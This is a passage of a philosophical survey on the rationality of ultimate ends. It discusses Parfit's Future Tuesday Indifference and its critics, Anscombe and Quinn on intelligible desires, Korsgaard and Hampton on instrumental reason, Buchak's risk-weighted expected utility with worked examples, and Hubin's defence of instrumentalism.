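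Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. In his example, a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her and regrets each one. We can infer from these ordinary facts alone that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their answer, *On the Econ within* (2016), that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. His example is persuasive, but it depends on trusting the woman's regret more than her appetite. Someone who regretted every slice of cake because of an eating disorder would have the same pattern of attitudes.

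The strongest recent reply is Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023). He distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how someone reached her attitudes, from structural rationality, which depends on whether her beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together. Beck defines purified preferences as those a person would have if she met the requirements of structural rationality. If they had to come from a perfect reasoning process instead, we might well need an inner agent to carry it out. We can say what would make someone's beliefs consistent without supposing that she contains such an agent, and he thinks we can do the same for her preferences.

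This answers the charge of bad psychology but leaves the problem that people can usually become consistent in more than one way. Someone who would value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller could settle on either figure, or on $5, and her preferences would be equally consistent. Beck accepts that his account can't resolve the debate by itself, and suggests combining it with the view that preferences are evidence of a person's welfare, not what her welfare consists in. An adviser could then prefer one consistent set of preferences to another because it was better evidence, but would need some idea of what makes a life go well to judge this.

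## Are some ends irrational in themselves?

An adviser who has to choose between two equally consistent sets of preferences needs a standard that doesn't come from those preferences. Value-based theories offer one, because they hold that what people have reason to want depends on what is worth wanting. On this view, someone can be wrong about her ultimate ends even if she knows all the facts and her preferences are fully consistent. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon are its best-known defenders. Parfit tried to refute the Humean alternative with an imaginary man who doesn't care what will happen to him on Tuesdays.

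### Reasons that come from the thing wanted

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, starts from the way people explain what they do. Someone who helps a stranger will usually say that he needed help, not that she wanted to help him. If she is reading a book, her reason may be that it is witty. In both cases she mentions something about her aim that makes it worth having. Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action*, illustrates the view with a trip to the shop for ice cream, where the reason to go is that eating it would be pleasant. Finding something pleasant is different from wanting it, since someone whose friends had to drag her to the gym can still find the exercise pleasant.

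People mostly want things that are worth having in some way, so value-based and desire-based theories usually recommend the same actions. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) thinks this helps explain why so many people accept a desire-based theory. The theories disagree more deeply about reasons for having a desire. Parfit distinguishes four possible reasons for the doctor to want her patient's pain to end.

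| Where the reason comes from | On a value-based theory | On a desire-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the pain, for its own sake | It would be good in itself | There is no such reason |
| The effects of ending the pain | He could enjoy life again, which is worth achieving | He could enjoy life again, which she wants |
| Her wanting it, for its own sake | Sympathy is good in itself | She wants to be sympathetic |
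| The effects of her wanting it | Her sympathy would comfort him, which is good | Her sympathy would comfort him, which she wants |

On a desire-based theory, any reason to want the pain to end must come from one of the doctor's desires. Having a desire is not a reason to have it, so the reason must come from a desire other than her desire for the pain to end, such as her wish to see him enjoy life again. But people want some things for their own sake, and on this theory they have no reason to want them in that way. Parfit concludes that desire-based theories are "built on sand", since they derive every reason from desires that nobody has reason to have.

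A Humean can answer that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and Parfit's stops at the claim that pain is bad. This is a fair reply, though Parfit can at least cite how the pain feels as a reason against it, whereas the Humean can say only that the doctor minds it.

Parfit also distinguishes whether a desire is rational from whether it is useful. If a prisoner knew that his captors would torture him tomorrow, he would be better off wanting them to, since he could then look forward to it. He would have a good reason to take a pill that gave him this desire. But Parfit thinks the desire would still be irrational, because nothing about torture makes it worth wanting.

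Value-based theorists disagree about what is worth wanting. Some think people ought to want whatever would be best for everyone, counted impartially. Others think people have more reason to care about themselves and those they love, or that some actions are worth doing to honour a value, such as loyalty to a dead friend. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* that there are also hybrid views, on which some reasons come from desires and others from value.

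### The man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a man who cares a great deal about his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday, he minds that day's pain as much as anyone would, but he doesn't care what he will feel on any future Tuesday. Parfit calls this Future Tuesday Indifference. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

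A man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays isn't making a factual mistake. He knows how much an operation will hurt and that he will be the one in pain, and he knows that Tuesday is only a conventional part of the calendar. He isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself. Expected utility theory can easily describe his preferences. Suppose agony has a value of −100 and mild pain −1, and each is multiplied by 0 if it falls on a future Tuesday and by 1 otherwise. On Monday, agony on Tuesday scores 0 and mild pain on Wednesday scores −1, so he chooses the agony. His preferences on Monday form a single ranking with no cycles.

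Parfit's argument has four steps.

1. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, with no false belief and no inconsistency.
2. His only ground for preferring it is that it will be on a Tuesday, and this is no reason to prefer it.
3. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. So a preference can be irrational without involving a false belief or an inconsistency.

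Parfit is attacking the claim that no desire is open to rational criticism unless it rests on a mistaken belief or clashes with the person's other desires. Because the claim is universal, a single counterexample would refute it, even an imaginary one. The case also threatens theories on which any desire gives a reason if it would survive full information and clear thinking. A defender could say that nobody thinking clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the definition of clear thinking must already include a list of irrational desires. If it is a prediction, it may be false, and even a correct prediction wouldn't explain what is wrong with the desire.

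The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Parfit uses "irrational" for anything open to rational criticism. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applies the word only to people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements about what they have reason to do. He would have to say Parfit's man is badly mistaken about his reasons but may not be irrational.

### What would such a man be like?

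The philosopher Sharon Street replied in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She argued that once we fill in the details of the man's life, either he is in conflict with himself or he is so unlike us that he no longer seems clearly irrational. In "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Richard Chappell describes her two ways of imagining him and proposes a third.

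Street first imagines that the man's concern returns at midnight, as it does in Parfit's description. Suppose he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays £1 to exchange it for the agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday he is horrified and pays another £1 to change it back. He now has his original booking and £2 less. His earlier and later selves are working against each other, almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday. If we disapprove of what he does on Monday, perhaps we are reacting to this conflict, or to his cruelty towards the self who will have the operation.

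This doesn't seem to explain everything wrong with his choice. He could make the conflict harmless by paying for a booking that nobody can change, but choosing the agony would look no more sensible. He could also remove the conflict by starting to care about future Tuesdays or by ceasing to mind pain on Tuesdays, and either would be enough if the conflict were the only fault.

Street's second version of the man, whom she calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. Perhaps through some quirk of evolution, he becomes detached from pain once a week, like a monk who can walk calmly over hot coals. He still feels the sensations but doesn't suffer from them, so scheduling his operations for Tuesdays is hardly foolish.

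Chappell objects that Indy's preferences depend on how pain affects him and have little to do with the day. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. In Chappell's own version, the man's psychology is the same all week and he cares about Tuesdays as such. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain hurts him as much as on any other day.

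- On Tuesday, a machine will give him the full experience of intense suffering, after tricking him into thinking that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from it.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

A man who really is indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the first. If Indy chooses the second, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and has only seemed indifferent because he doesn't usually suffer then. If he chooses the first, he no longer seems reasonable.

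This is a good answer to the charge that Parfit's case works only because it is underdescribed. But Street can still say that the man who chooses the first option is coherent, just very strange. In her view, people's reasons depend on what they themselves value, so an eccentric whose values fit together has whatever reasons those values give him. Chappell replies that the man's choice seems as irrational as ever, and someone who doesn't share that reaction has no further argument to consider.

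Parfit expected readers to complain that the man was too bizarre to discuss, so he added cases closer to ordinary life. Many people care more about the near future than the distant future. Parfit imagines someone who cares fully about pain in the next year and half as much about any pain after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. A pain's distance may be some reason to care less about it, but it is hard to see why a pain in the 53rd week should matter only half as much as one in the 52nd.

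Another man is very generous to anyone who lives within a mile of his home and cares little about anyone further away. After a flood, he gives freely to victims who live just within a mile and ignores those just beyond it. He really does care less about the people further away, and isn't just following a policy to limit his giving. Parfit calls this irrational too, because a slightly greater distance is no reason to care less about someone's suffering.

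The one-mile case is less dramatic than the Tuesday case but harder to explain away, because the man doesn't regret his choices later and is as easy to imagine as any other donor. A Humean can say that he is only peculiar, but most people would probably want to ask him why a mile, and would expect him to feel some pressure to answer.

### Counting the desires he will have

Desire-based theorists may be able to criticise the Tuesday man without accepting that pain gives people reasons regardless of what they want. When Tuesday comes, he will desperately want the agony to stop. If future desires give people reasons now, he has a strong reason on Monday to choose the pain on Wednesday instead.

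Parfit later turned the point about pain into what he called the Agony Argument. As Sobel summarises it in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, theories that base reasons on desires can't account for this, and so those theories are false. Sobel agrees that everyone has this reason but thinks desire-based theories can account for it.

Parfit replies in the 2001 paper that desire-based theories appeal only to a person's present desires, including those she would have now if she deliberated with full information. He imagines a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and still wouldn't after learning all the facts. In his view, anyone who says she has a reason to stop because she will later want to be healthy is already relying on a value-based theory.

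That seems too quick, since someone could hold that every reason depends on a desire without holding that the desire must be a present one. But the Humean would then lose one attraction of her view, which was that nobody could shrug off a criticism based on what he himself cared about. On Monday, the Tuesday man doesn't care what he will want tomorrow, so he can shrug off a criticism based on tomorrow's desires as easily as the poisoner shrugs off an appeal to the general happiness.

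### A saucer of mud and a room full of radios

Two older examples concern whether a bare desire can make sense of an action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe invites anyone who thinks people can want just anything to tell someone "I want a saucer of mud". The listener will ask what the mud is for. If the speaker says it isn't for anything, the listener will try to find out what is attractive about it, perhaps that it symbolises something or that he likes the feel of it. If he rejects every suggestion and insists that he simply wants it, the listener will begin to doubt whether they understand him.

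Anscombe argues that a desire is intelligible only if the person sees some good in what they want, even if they are wrong about what is good. She discusses Satan's line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", and thinks it makes sense if he values the freedom of a will that never submits. The man's desire for the mud may not meet this requirement. Some Humeans reject even this requirement, and think a person with strange enough desires could want the mud for its own sake without any confusion.

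In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who is in a state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, he isn't trying to avoid silence, and he sees nothing good in what he does. Quinn thinks that this state doesn't give him even a weak reason to turn on radios.

If that is right, a disposition to bring something about can't by itself give anyone a reason. This is a problem for theories on which a desire is only such a disposition, and especially for revealed preference theorists, who identify preferences with patterns of choice. If the man always turns on the radio when he could do something else, they would have to assign a higher utility to the radio being on, and then it would be rational for him to keep turning it on.

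The best Humean reply is that the man doesn't really desire to turn on radios but has something more like a twitch. A real desire also affects what a person notices, hopes for and is disappointed by. This seems a good defence of desire-based theories in general. But even if the radio man daydreams about silent radios and is very disappointed when someone else gets to one before him, it is still not obvious that he has a reason to turn them on. He might have a reason to avoid the disappointment, but Parfit could accept that, because disappointment is unpleasant.

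### What would make an end worth having?

Someone who agrees with Parfit about Tuesdays may still wonder what kind of fact makes agony worth avoiding. In *Reasons and Motivation*, Parfit (1997) describes himself as a non-reductive normative realist, meaning that he thinks there are truths about reasons that can't be restated as truths about psychology or any other part of nature. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) compares fundamental truths about reasons to truths of mathematics and logic. He thinks the nature of agony would give people a reason to avoid it whatever the universe contained, just as two and two would make four.

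Scanlon answers in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014) that every subject has its own standards for settling what is true. We settle questions of arithmetic by mathematical reasoning, and questions about reasons by thinking carefully about reasons. A subject can still be discredited if its claims conflict with what we know from elsewhere, as claims about witches conflict with science. But nothing in science conflicts with the claim that pain is worth avoiding.

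Expressivists reject the comparison with mathematics. They hold that someone who calls an end worthwhile is expressing a plan or an attitude, not describing a fact. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that this view is hard to confine to ends, since reasons for belief are arguably just as normative. This matters for the Humean, who wants to tell the poisoner that he has no good reason to believe that drug C is lethal. If there are facts about what people have reason to believe, then being unobservable can't be a decisive objection to facts about ends.

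A harder problem for Scanlon is that his account may be too permissive. A community could talk about "shmeasons", which count in favour of causing pain, and reason about them as carefully as we reason about reasons. In 2006, Street made the related argument that other communities' evaluative words could have referred to different properties, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose use was better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses Timothy Williamson's reply that both communities could be stating truths about different things, and that those truths wouldn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

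That protects the claim that there are truths about value, but not the authority of those truths. If a member of the community asked why he should follow reasons rather than shmeasons, we could tell him only that he has most reason to, and he could reply that he has most shmeason not to. Parfit would say that "should" in the man's question is already about reasons. Parfit may be right about what the question means, but that doesn't give the man anything he is bound to care about.

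### How could anyone know?

Parfit holds that people can see that they have a reason to avoid future agony much as they can see that 1 + 1 = 2 (Farnam Street, *Does Anything Matter*). Adams (1989) questions this because Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he wouldn't give to other sensations, such as the smell of eucalyptus, and offers no argument for the difference. Adams expects Parfit to reply that the difference is obviously right, which would be another appeal to intuition. Few people, if any, would disagree about pain and eucalyptus, but appeals to intuition are less convincing when people's intuitions conflict.

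Street also argues that the intuitions are unreliable. Creatures who hated pain and loved their children left more descendants, whether or not pain is bad and children are worth loving. If the truth about what matters doesn't depend on our attitudes, evolution would have given us attitudes that match it only by a remarkable coincidence. Hopster (2019) replies that the size of the coincidence depends on which other judgements we could have ended up with. He concludes that the challenge can succeed against particular kinds of realism without refuting all of them.

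Scanlon thinks we can justify claims about reasons by what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. We compare our judgements about particular cases with our general principles, and revise whichever seems less secure until they fit together. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), a discussion of Parfit's last book, Chappell adds that people can test a few of their beliefs against the rest but can't sensibly demand a proof of all of them at once. Nobody could meet that demand for beliefs about the physical world either.

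But the method starts from the judgements a person already has. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, who aims solely to make others suffer. If Caligula compared his principles with his judgements about particular tortures, he might find that they already fitted. Parfit could say that Caligula is like a conspiracy theorist whose beliefs all support each other but are false. That seems to be the right reply, although we often have an independent way to check the conspiracy theorist's claims.

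### What if people never agree?

Disagreement worried Parfit more than it worried most of his opponents. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he was deeply unsettled that philosophers as good as Bernard Williams, Gibbard and Street held views so unlike his own. He hoped people would come to hold similar beliefs about reasons if they knew the relevant facts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

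Parfit's own objection to the theory of informed preferences also applies to this hope. The claim is trivial if we count anyone who still disagrees as subject to a distorting influence. If we instead identify distorting influences independently of the disagreement, the claim is a prediction that nobody has the evidence to support. In his last book, Parfit tried to show that Gibbard and the naturalist Peter Railton held views compatible with his. Laskowski (2018), in *Parfit, Derek. On What Matters. Vol. 3*, argues that Parfit gives no strong reason to think that the rival schools agree.

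Scanlon is less worried, because he doesn't think that a truth about reasons has to be one that everyone would accept. He also allows that some questions about reasons may have no definite answer. A musician choosing between performing and teaching, for example, may not have a stronger reason to do either. This makes disagreement less threatening in hard cases, which are most of the cases people argue about, but it doesn't provide a way to settle a dispute with Caligula.

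### Strange lives that harm nobody

A theory that ranks ends could easily be used to call people irrational just for being unusual. Parfit tried to avoid this. He borrowed from Thomas Nagel the case of a person who likes the idea of there being parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, and called it "an excellent whim". He also discussed a story about couples who leap to their deaths at the height of their ecstasy because they want their lives to end at the best moment. He didn't think this clearly irrational.

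Parfit also exempted likes and dislikes of present sensations from rational criticism. Some people love cold showers and others hate them. Many people can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind other squeaks that sound almost the same. Parfit thought none of them was making a mistake. But what people want in light of their likes and dislikes can be irrational, for instance if someone who hates cold showers chooses one over a warm shower for no reason.

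Rawls imagined a harder case, a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Parfit can say that this man has a reason to count grass because he enjoys it. If the man didn't enjoy it, and saw nothing interesting or beautiful in it, Parfit would have to say that the man was wasting his life. Some people will find that judgement intolerant, but a friend who shared it needn't interfere, and might be a better friend than one who had no opinion.

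Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, argues that these exemptions concede too much. If someone has a reason to choose strawberry over vanilla only because she likes it more, her reason seems to come from her attitude. Parfit and Scanlon reply that it comes from the pleasure. Sobel finds neither account of how this works satisfactory, and concludes that nobody yet has a plausible alternative to the desire-based explanation of taste. He seems to have found a real weakness. Parfit agrees that likings are neither rational nor irrational, and that they make a sensation pleasant or painful. So his best examples of reasons that don't depend on desires are about pain, which depends on something very like a desire.

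### Irrational ends and immoral ends

Parfit gives three examples of irrational concern, none of which involves malice. One man does not care about his own pain on Tuesdays, another does not care about his own pain more than a year away, and the third is more generous than most people. Parfit thinks each pattern of concern is irrational because it has an arbitrary cutoff, based on when or where the suffering happens and not on what it is like.

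Parfit says that a person with no concern for others is "deplorable" but may not be irrational. So a man who gives freely, but only within a mile of his home, is open to a rational criticism that a completely selfish man may escape, though the giver is surely the better person. In the 1984 book, Parfit also considers the claim that rationality requires everyone to care about morality and other people's needs. He leaves this open, saying that a value-based theorist could accept or reject it.

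The Tuesday case therefore does little to show that the poisoner's end is irrational. He isn't choosing the worse of two pains for himself, and the difference between his patient's life and death is real. To show that his end is irrational, we would need to show that he has a strong reason to care about the patient's life and is failing to respond to it. The claim that agony gives a reason to the person who will feel it doesn't imply this. Many value-based theorists think that other people's suffering gives everyone reasons, but they need a separate argument for that, and a Humean could reject it while accepting everything Parfit says about Tuesdays.

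Objecting to arbitrariness also misses what is wrong with most cruelty. If a poisoner hated only patients who lived within a mile of the hospital, Parfit could tell him that the distance was no reason to single them out, but the poisoner could meet that objection by hating all his patients equally.

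## Does reasoning from ends to means presuppose a standard for ends?

Humeans accept one rational criticism of the poisoner, that he shouldn't give drug A because it won't achieve what he wants. Christine Korsgaard and Jean Hampton argued in the 1990s that criticisms of this kind depend on standards that aren't only about means. If they are right, nobody can consistently hold instrumentalism, the view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality.

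That view can mean several things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality explains. Most instrumentalists mean that a person's reasons all come from what she wants or values, and that she can deliberate only about how to get it. If the view means that people's intentions can clash only when they fail to take the means to an end, it looks false, because a man who intends to spend all of Saturday in Paris and all of it in Rome makes a different mistake. The view also can't mean only that reasons pass from ends to means, since that alone gives nobody a reason to do anything.

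### Korsgaard on willing an end

A woman decides to write a novel. She has a job, so she knows she will finish the book only if she writes in the evenings, but every evening she watches television. She has no false beliefs and she still intends to write the novel. Almost everyone would call this irrational. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008, first published 1997) asks what makes it irrational.

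1. To will an end is more than to want it. Someone who wills an end commits herself to bringing it about, and so to taking the necessary means.
2. The woman on the sofa violates a requirement only if this commitment still binds her when she would rather watch television.
3. If she has no reason to have the end except that she chose it, she may drop it whenever she likes.
4. A commitment that she may drop whenever she likes doesn't bind her to anything.
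5. So she ought to take the means only if some norm also gives her reason to have the end and keep it.

Korsgaard concludes that nobody has to take the means to their ends unless there are also some ends that people ought to have.

Korsgaard also presents the problem as a dilemma about what the woman's end is. If people's ends are whatever they actually pursue, the woman's end was to watch television, and she achieved it. On this view, nobody could ever fail to take the means to their ends. If her end is to write the novel, which is what she really wants, the instrumentalist must think she ought to pursue what she really wants even when something else tempts her. Korsgaard says this is a norm about ends.

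Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that the first option is hopeless. He compares revealed preference theorists to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who claims that the sun obeys him but orders it to set only when it was going to set anyway. Suppose Arnold pays a dollar to sit in a jacuzzi, a dollar for the sauna, a dollar for the pool and a dollar to get back into the jacuzzi. His payments follow the same pattern as those of the collector in the money pump, but he is enjoying himself. An observer who identifies preferences with behaviour can't tell the two apart, and so can't show that the collector is irrational.

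But Humeans don't have to identify ends with behaviour. Hubin describes Amelia, who keeps saying things that start quarrels with her overbearing mother. She makes the remarks deliberately but doesn't want the quarrels, so she has a reason to stop. She might also aim at harmony because she hopes it will lead to a healthier relationship. If in fact only standing up to her mother would do that, her own end of a healthier relationship gives her a reason not to pursue harmony.

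On the other side of the dilemma, Hubin points out that "people ought to pursue what they really want" just restates the Humean view. Humeans have always accepted that norm, and Korsgaard asks what entitles them to it.

### Commitments that people may drop

Step 4 is doubtful. John Broome and others understand the requirement to take the means as ruling out a combination of attitudes: intending to write the novel, believing that this requires intending to write in the evenings, and not intending to do so. The woman could comply by giving up the novel, just as a chess player is bound by the rules only until she resigns. She needn't have had a good reason to start the novel.

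Korsgaard could reply that we then have no way to distinguish a woman who shirks from one who abandons her novel every evening and takes it up again every morning. But we usually can, because the shirker worries about how little she has written and turns down other projects to leave room for this one. Jonathan Way argued in 2012 that an intention takes up a person's mental resources in such ways, and that she wastes them if she won't take the means. That would give the woman a reason to avoid intending to write a novel without taking the means, but no reason to write novels.

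Weak-willed ends are a problem for step 1, at least as Korsgaard understands it. She thinks someone who wills an end must see it as good in some way and believe they have a reason to pursue it. But a man who has given up smoking may see nothing good in having a cigarette, decide to buy some anyway, and set off without any money. He has failed to take the means to an end he never thought was good. People can also pursue such ends with great skill. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls this "cleverness" and thinks a theory of instrumental rationality should account for it. Korsgaard might insist that the smoker sees some good in the cigarette, such as relief from his craving. That is often true, but it is hard to believe that it must be.

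Her second argument doesn't depend on the value of any particular end. She argues that people who always give way to timidity, idleness or depression never really will anything, because their desires take turns controlling them, and so they no longer exist as agents. Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver have objected that this is only a reason not to give way too often, since someone who wastes one evening through idleness is irrational that evening but still an agent.

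A different response is that the would-be novelist doesn't intend to write a novel at all, even if she tells her friends she does. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, is sceptical about the instrumental norm, and the encyclopedia entry lists him among those who think that nobody can intend an end while failing to intend the means she believes necessary. If so, Korsgaard's question doesn't arise, because nobody can break the norm. But this answer creates a serious problem for Humeans. They could no longer say that the man who sits singing on the windowsill of a burning hotel is irrational, because they would have to say that he doesn't intend to live.

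Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out the poisoner's end. If willing an end involves believing that there is a reason for it, he can easily meet the condition by believing that his patient deserves to die. Korsgaard needs a further argument that some ends really are required and that his end conflicts with them. She looks for it in autonomy, an agent's capacity to govern itself by laws it gives itself, and she thinks the moral law follows from autonomy too.

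### Hampton on the axioms

Hampton argued in 1994 that expected utility theory is not purely instrumental, although many people regard it as a precise version of instrumental rationality.

1. A purely instrumental theory can criticise a preference only for serving the person's ends badly.
2. Expected utility theory also rules out preferences that violate its axioms, whatever the person's ends are.
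3. A person's ends needn't require her to obey the axioms.
4. So the theory contains a standard for preferences that isn't instrumental.

Broome argued that we can't apply the consistency axioms until we know which differences between outcomes matter. Hampton's argument applies even when everyone agrees about the outcomes. Its controversial step is the third, and attitudes to risk are a good test of it.

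Ruth and Dana run a vaccination programme. Both want to vaccinate as many children as possible, and both think each additional child matters as much as the one before. They can send their only van to some nearby villages, where it will certainly reach 40 children, or to a remote district, where it will reach 100 if the road is open and none if it isn't. They agree that the road is as likely to be open as closed. Dana prefers the district, because the van would reach 50 children there on average. Ruth prefers the villages, because she isn't willing to accept an even chance of helping nobody in exchange for a better average.

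If utility is simply the number of children vaccinated, expected utility theory implies that Ruth is wrong. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a more permissive rule, which she called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the formula is

REU = u(worse outcome) + r(p) × (u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome)).

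The calculation starts with the least the person will get, then adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of that improvement. The function r is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility, which is the version Dana follows. We can represent Ruth's caution by setting r(p) = p².

| | Villages | District | Choice |
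|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, r(p) = p | 40 | 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 | district |
| Ruth, r(p) = p² | 40 | 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 | villages |

Dana would choose the district whenever the chance of an open road was above 40 per cent, and Ruth only when it was above about 63 per cent. Buchak thinks both can be rational. In her view, people with the same desires and beliefs can still differ in how they weigh a gamble's worse outcomes against its better ones, and instrumental rationality doesn't require any particular weighting.

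A defender of expected utility theory can reply that we have misdescribed what Ruth wants. If reaching 40 children is worth more than half as much to her as reaching 100, she maximises expected utility by choosing the villages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method would assign her such utilities. Ruth will object that she values every child equally, but she may be mistaken about what she values.

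This reply doesn't work for every case. No utility function for money makes Allais's choices, A over B and D over C in the table below, maximise expected utility, but the choices fit Buchak's rule. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million francs a utility of 1 and 500 million a utility of 2, and r(p) is again p². With three prizes there can be two improvements to add, each multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well.

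| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of 500 million, 89% of 100 million | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of 100 million | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of 500 million | 0.2 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |

By Buchak's rule, A beats B and D beats C, as Allais thought, and we haven't had to add regret to the outcomes.

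Instrumentalists do better to reply that people who break the axioms frustrate their own plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory, Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will over time either be inconsistent or choose on grounds other than consequences.

We can see how by splitting Allais's first choice into two stages. Suppose a woman who follows Buchak's rule, with the numbers above, enters a draw. She has an 89 per cent chance of receiving 100 million. Otherwise she will choose between 100 million for certain and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of winning 500 million. Before the draw, planning to take the certain sum amounts to lottery A and planning to gamble amounts to B. She prefers A, so she plans to take the certain sum. But if she gets to choose, the gamble is worth (10/11)²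 × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the certain sum. She will gamble, although she might have paid someone beforehand to stop her. Someone who maximised expected utility with the same utilities would plan to gamble and then do so.

This is a real disadvantage by the woman's own ends, so it counts against step 3. But it arises only when people choose in stages, whereas Ruth is sending one van on one morning. The woman could also avoid it by sticking to her plan. It seems too strong to say that Ruth's ends require her to choose the district because she might one day do badly in a different problem.

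So Hampton appears to be right that the theory isn't purely instrumental. Buchak's rule has axioms of its own, so Hampton could make a similar point about it. But this extra standard is about how to rank gambles and doesn't specify what to want. A poisoner as cautious as Ruth would value drug B at 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 and drug A at only 0.1, so he would still gamble on killing his patient.

### Achilles, the tortoise and the means

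Some instrumentalists argue that means-end reasoning has a special status that no standard for ends could share. They draw on a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades it to accept a further premise, that if the first two claims are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever, because the tortoise isn't willing to infer anything from the premises it accepts.

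In 2001 James Dreier applied this to someone who, like the man in the burning hotel, won't reason from ends to means. Suppose we give him a new desire, to take the means to his ends. He now has two ends and doesn't take the means to either. Dreier infers that means-end reasoning can't be just another end that people may have or lack, and that we couldn't give any reasons for action to someone who didn't reason this way. He concludes that instrumental reasons are the only ultimate kind.

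Peter Railton used the same regress in 1997 to answer a sceptic who asks why she should be rational. He thinks she is already asking whether being rational would serve her ends, and so has committed herself to reasoning about means. Ralph Wedgwood replies that someone who has a capacity can still ask why she should exercise it.

Dreier's first conclusion is persuasive, but the second doesn't follow. People need to be able to hear to take spoken advice, but not all good advice is about hearing. Similarly, a person may need to reason about means to act on any reason, although some of her reasons come from other people's needs. The parallel with belief doesn't support Dreier either. If smoke is pouring under the door, the tortoise has a reason to believe that the building is on fire, whether or not it is disposed to infer this.

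In 2009 Korsgaard used the regress against a different opponent, the realist who thinks it is simply a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends. She argued that someone could accept this fact and still ask why he should apply it to what he does. The realist can answer that anyone who accepts that he ought to do something, and then asks why he should, hasn't understood what he accepted. Whether or not that answer satisfies Korsgaard, the regress seems to be about the difference between accepting a standard and acting on it, which exists for any standard.

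### Reasons without a further ground

Hubin thinks instrumentalists can answer Korsgaard's challenge without claiming that means have any special status. He sets out three claims that together imply practical reason never supports any action.

1. Practical reason supports an action only because it serves one of the agent's ends.
2. An end can't give anyone a reason for the means unless there is a reason for the end.
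3. There are no reasons for or against ultimate ends in themselves.

Korsgaard would give up the third claim. Hubin gives up the second, and defends this with an analogy from law. A parking rule is legally valid if the council made it under powers from parliament, and parliament's own powers come from some more basic rule. The chain has to stop at a most basic rule, which the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought we must presuppose is valid. H. L. A. Hart replied that this rule is the test of validity, so it is neither valid nor invalid itself. It plays this role because officials and citizens accept it. Asking whether it is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long.

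Hubin thinks an agent's ultimate ends play a similar role. They are brute facts about her psychology, and it is neither rational nor irrational to have them. An action is rationally advisable if it stands in the right relation to them, because that is what "rationally advisable" means.

He allows one way to criticise an ultimate end, by showing that having it gets in the way of the person's other ends. Amelia may value a healthy relationship with her mother for its own sake, know that she can't have one, and be unable to stop trying. If the effort ruins everything else she cares about, she has a reason to get rid of the end if she can do so without too much difficulty or loss, though the end isn't irrational in itself.

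The analogy shows that instrumentalists can be consistent, but Hubin accepts that they have to give up the claim that judgements of rational advisability settle how to act, all things considered. On his account, these judgements evaluate actions from the agent's own point of view, which is only one of those from which we give advice. A lawyer can truly say that a wicked statute is valid and add that nobody should obey it. Similarly, Hubin can say that an action is rationally advisable for someone and add that the person shouldn't do it. He says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them.

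This seems the best available answer to Korsgaard. It lets us describe what follows from a person's ends, but calling an action "rational" in this sense doesn't settle whether to do it.

### Raz, Sobel and the beer

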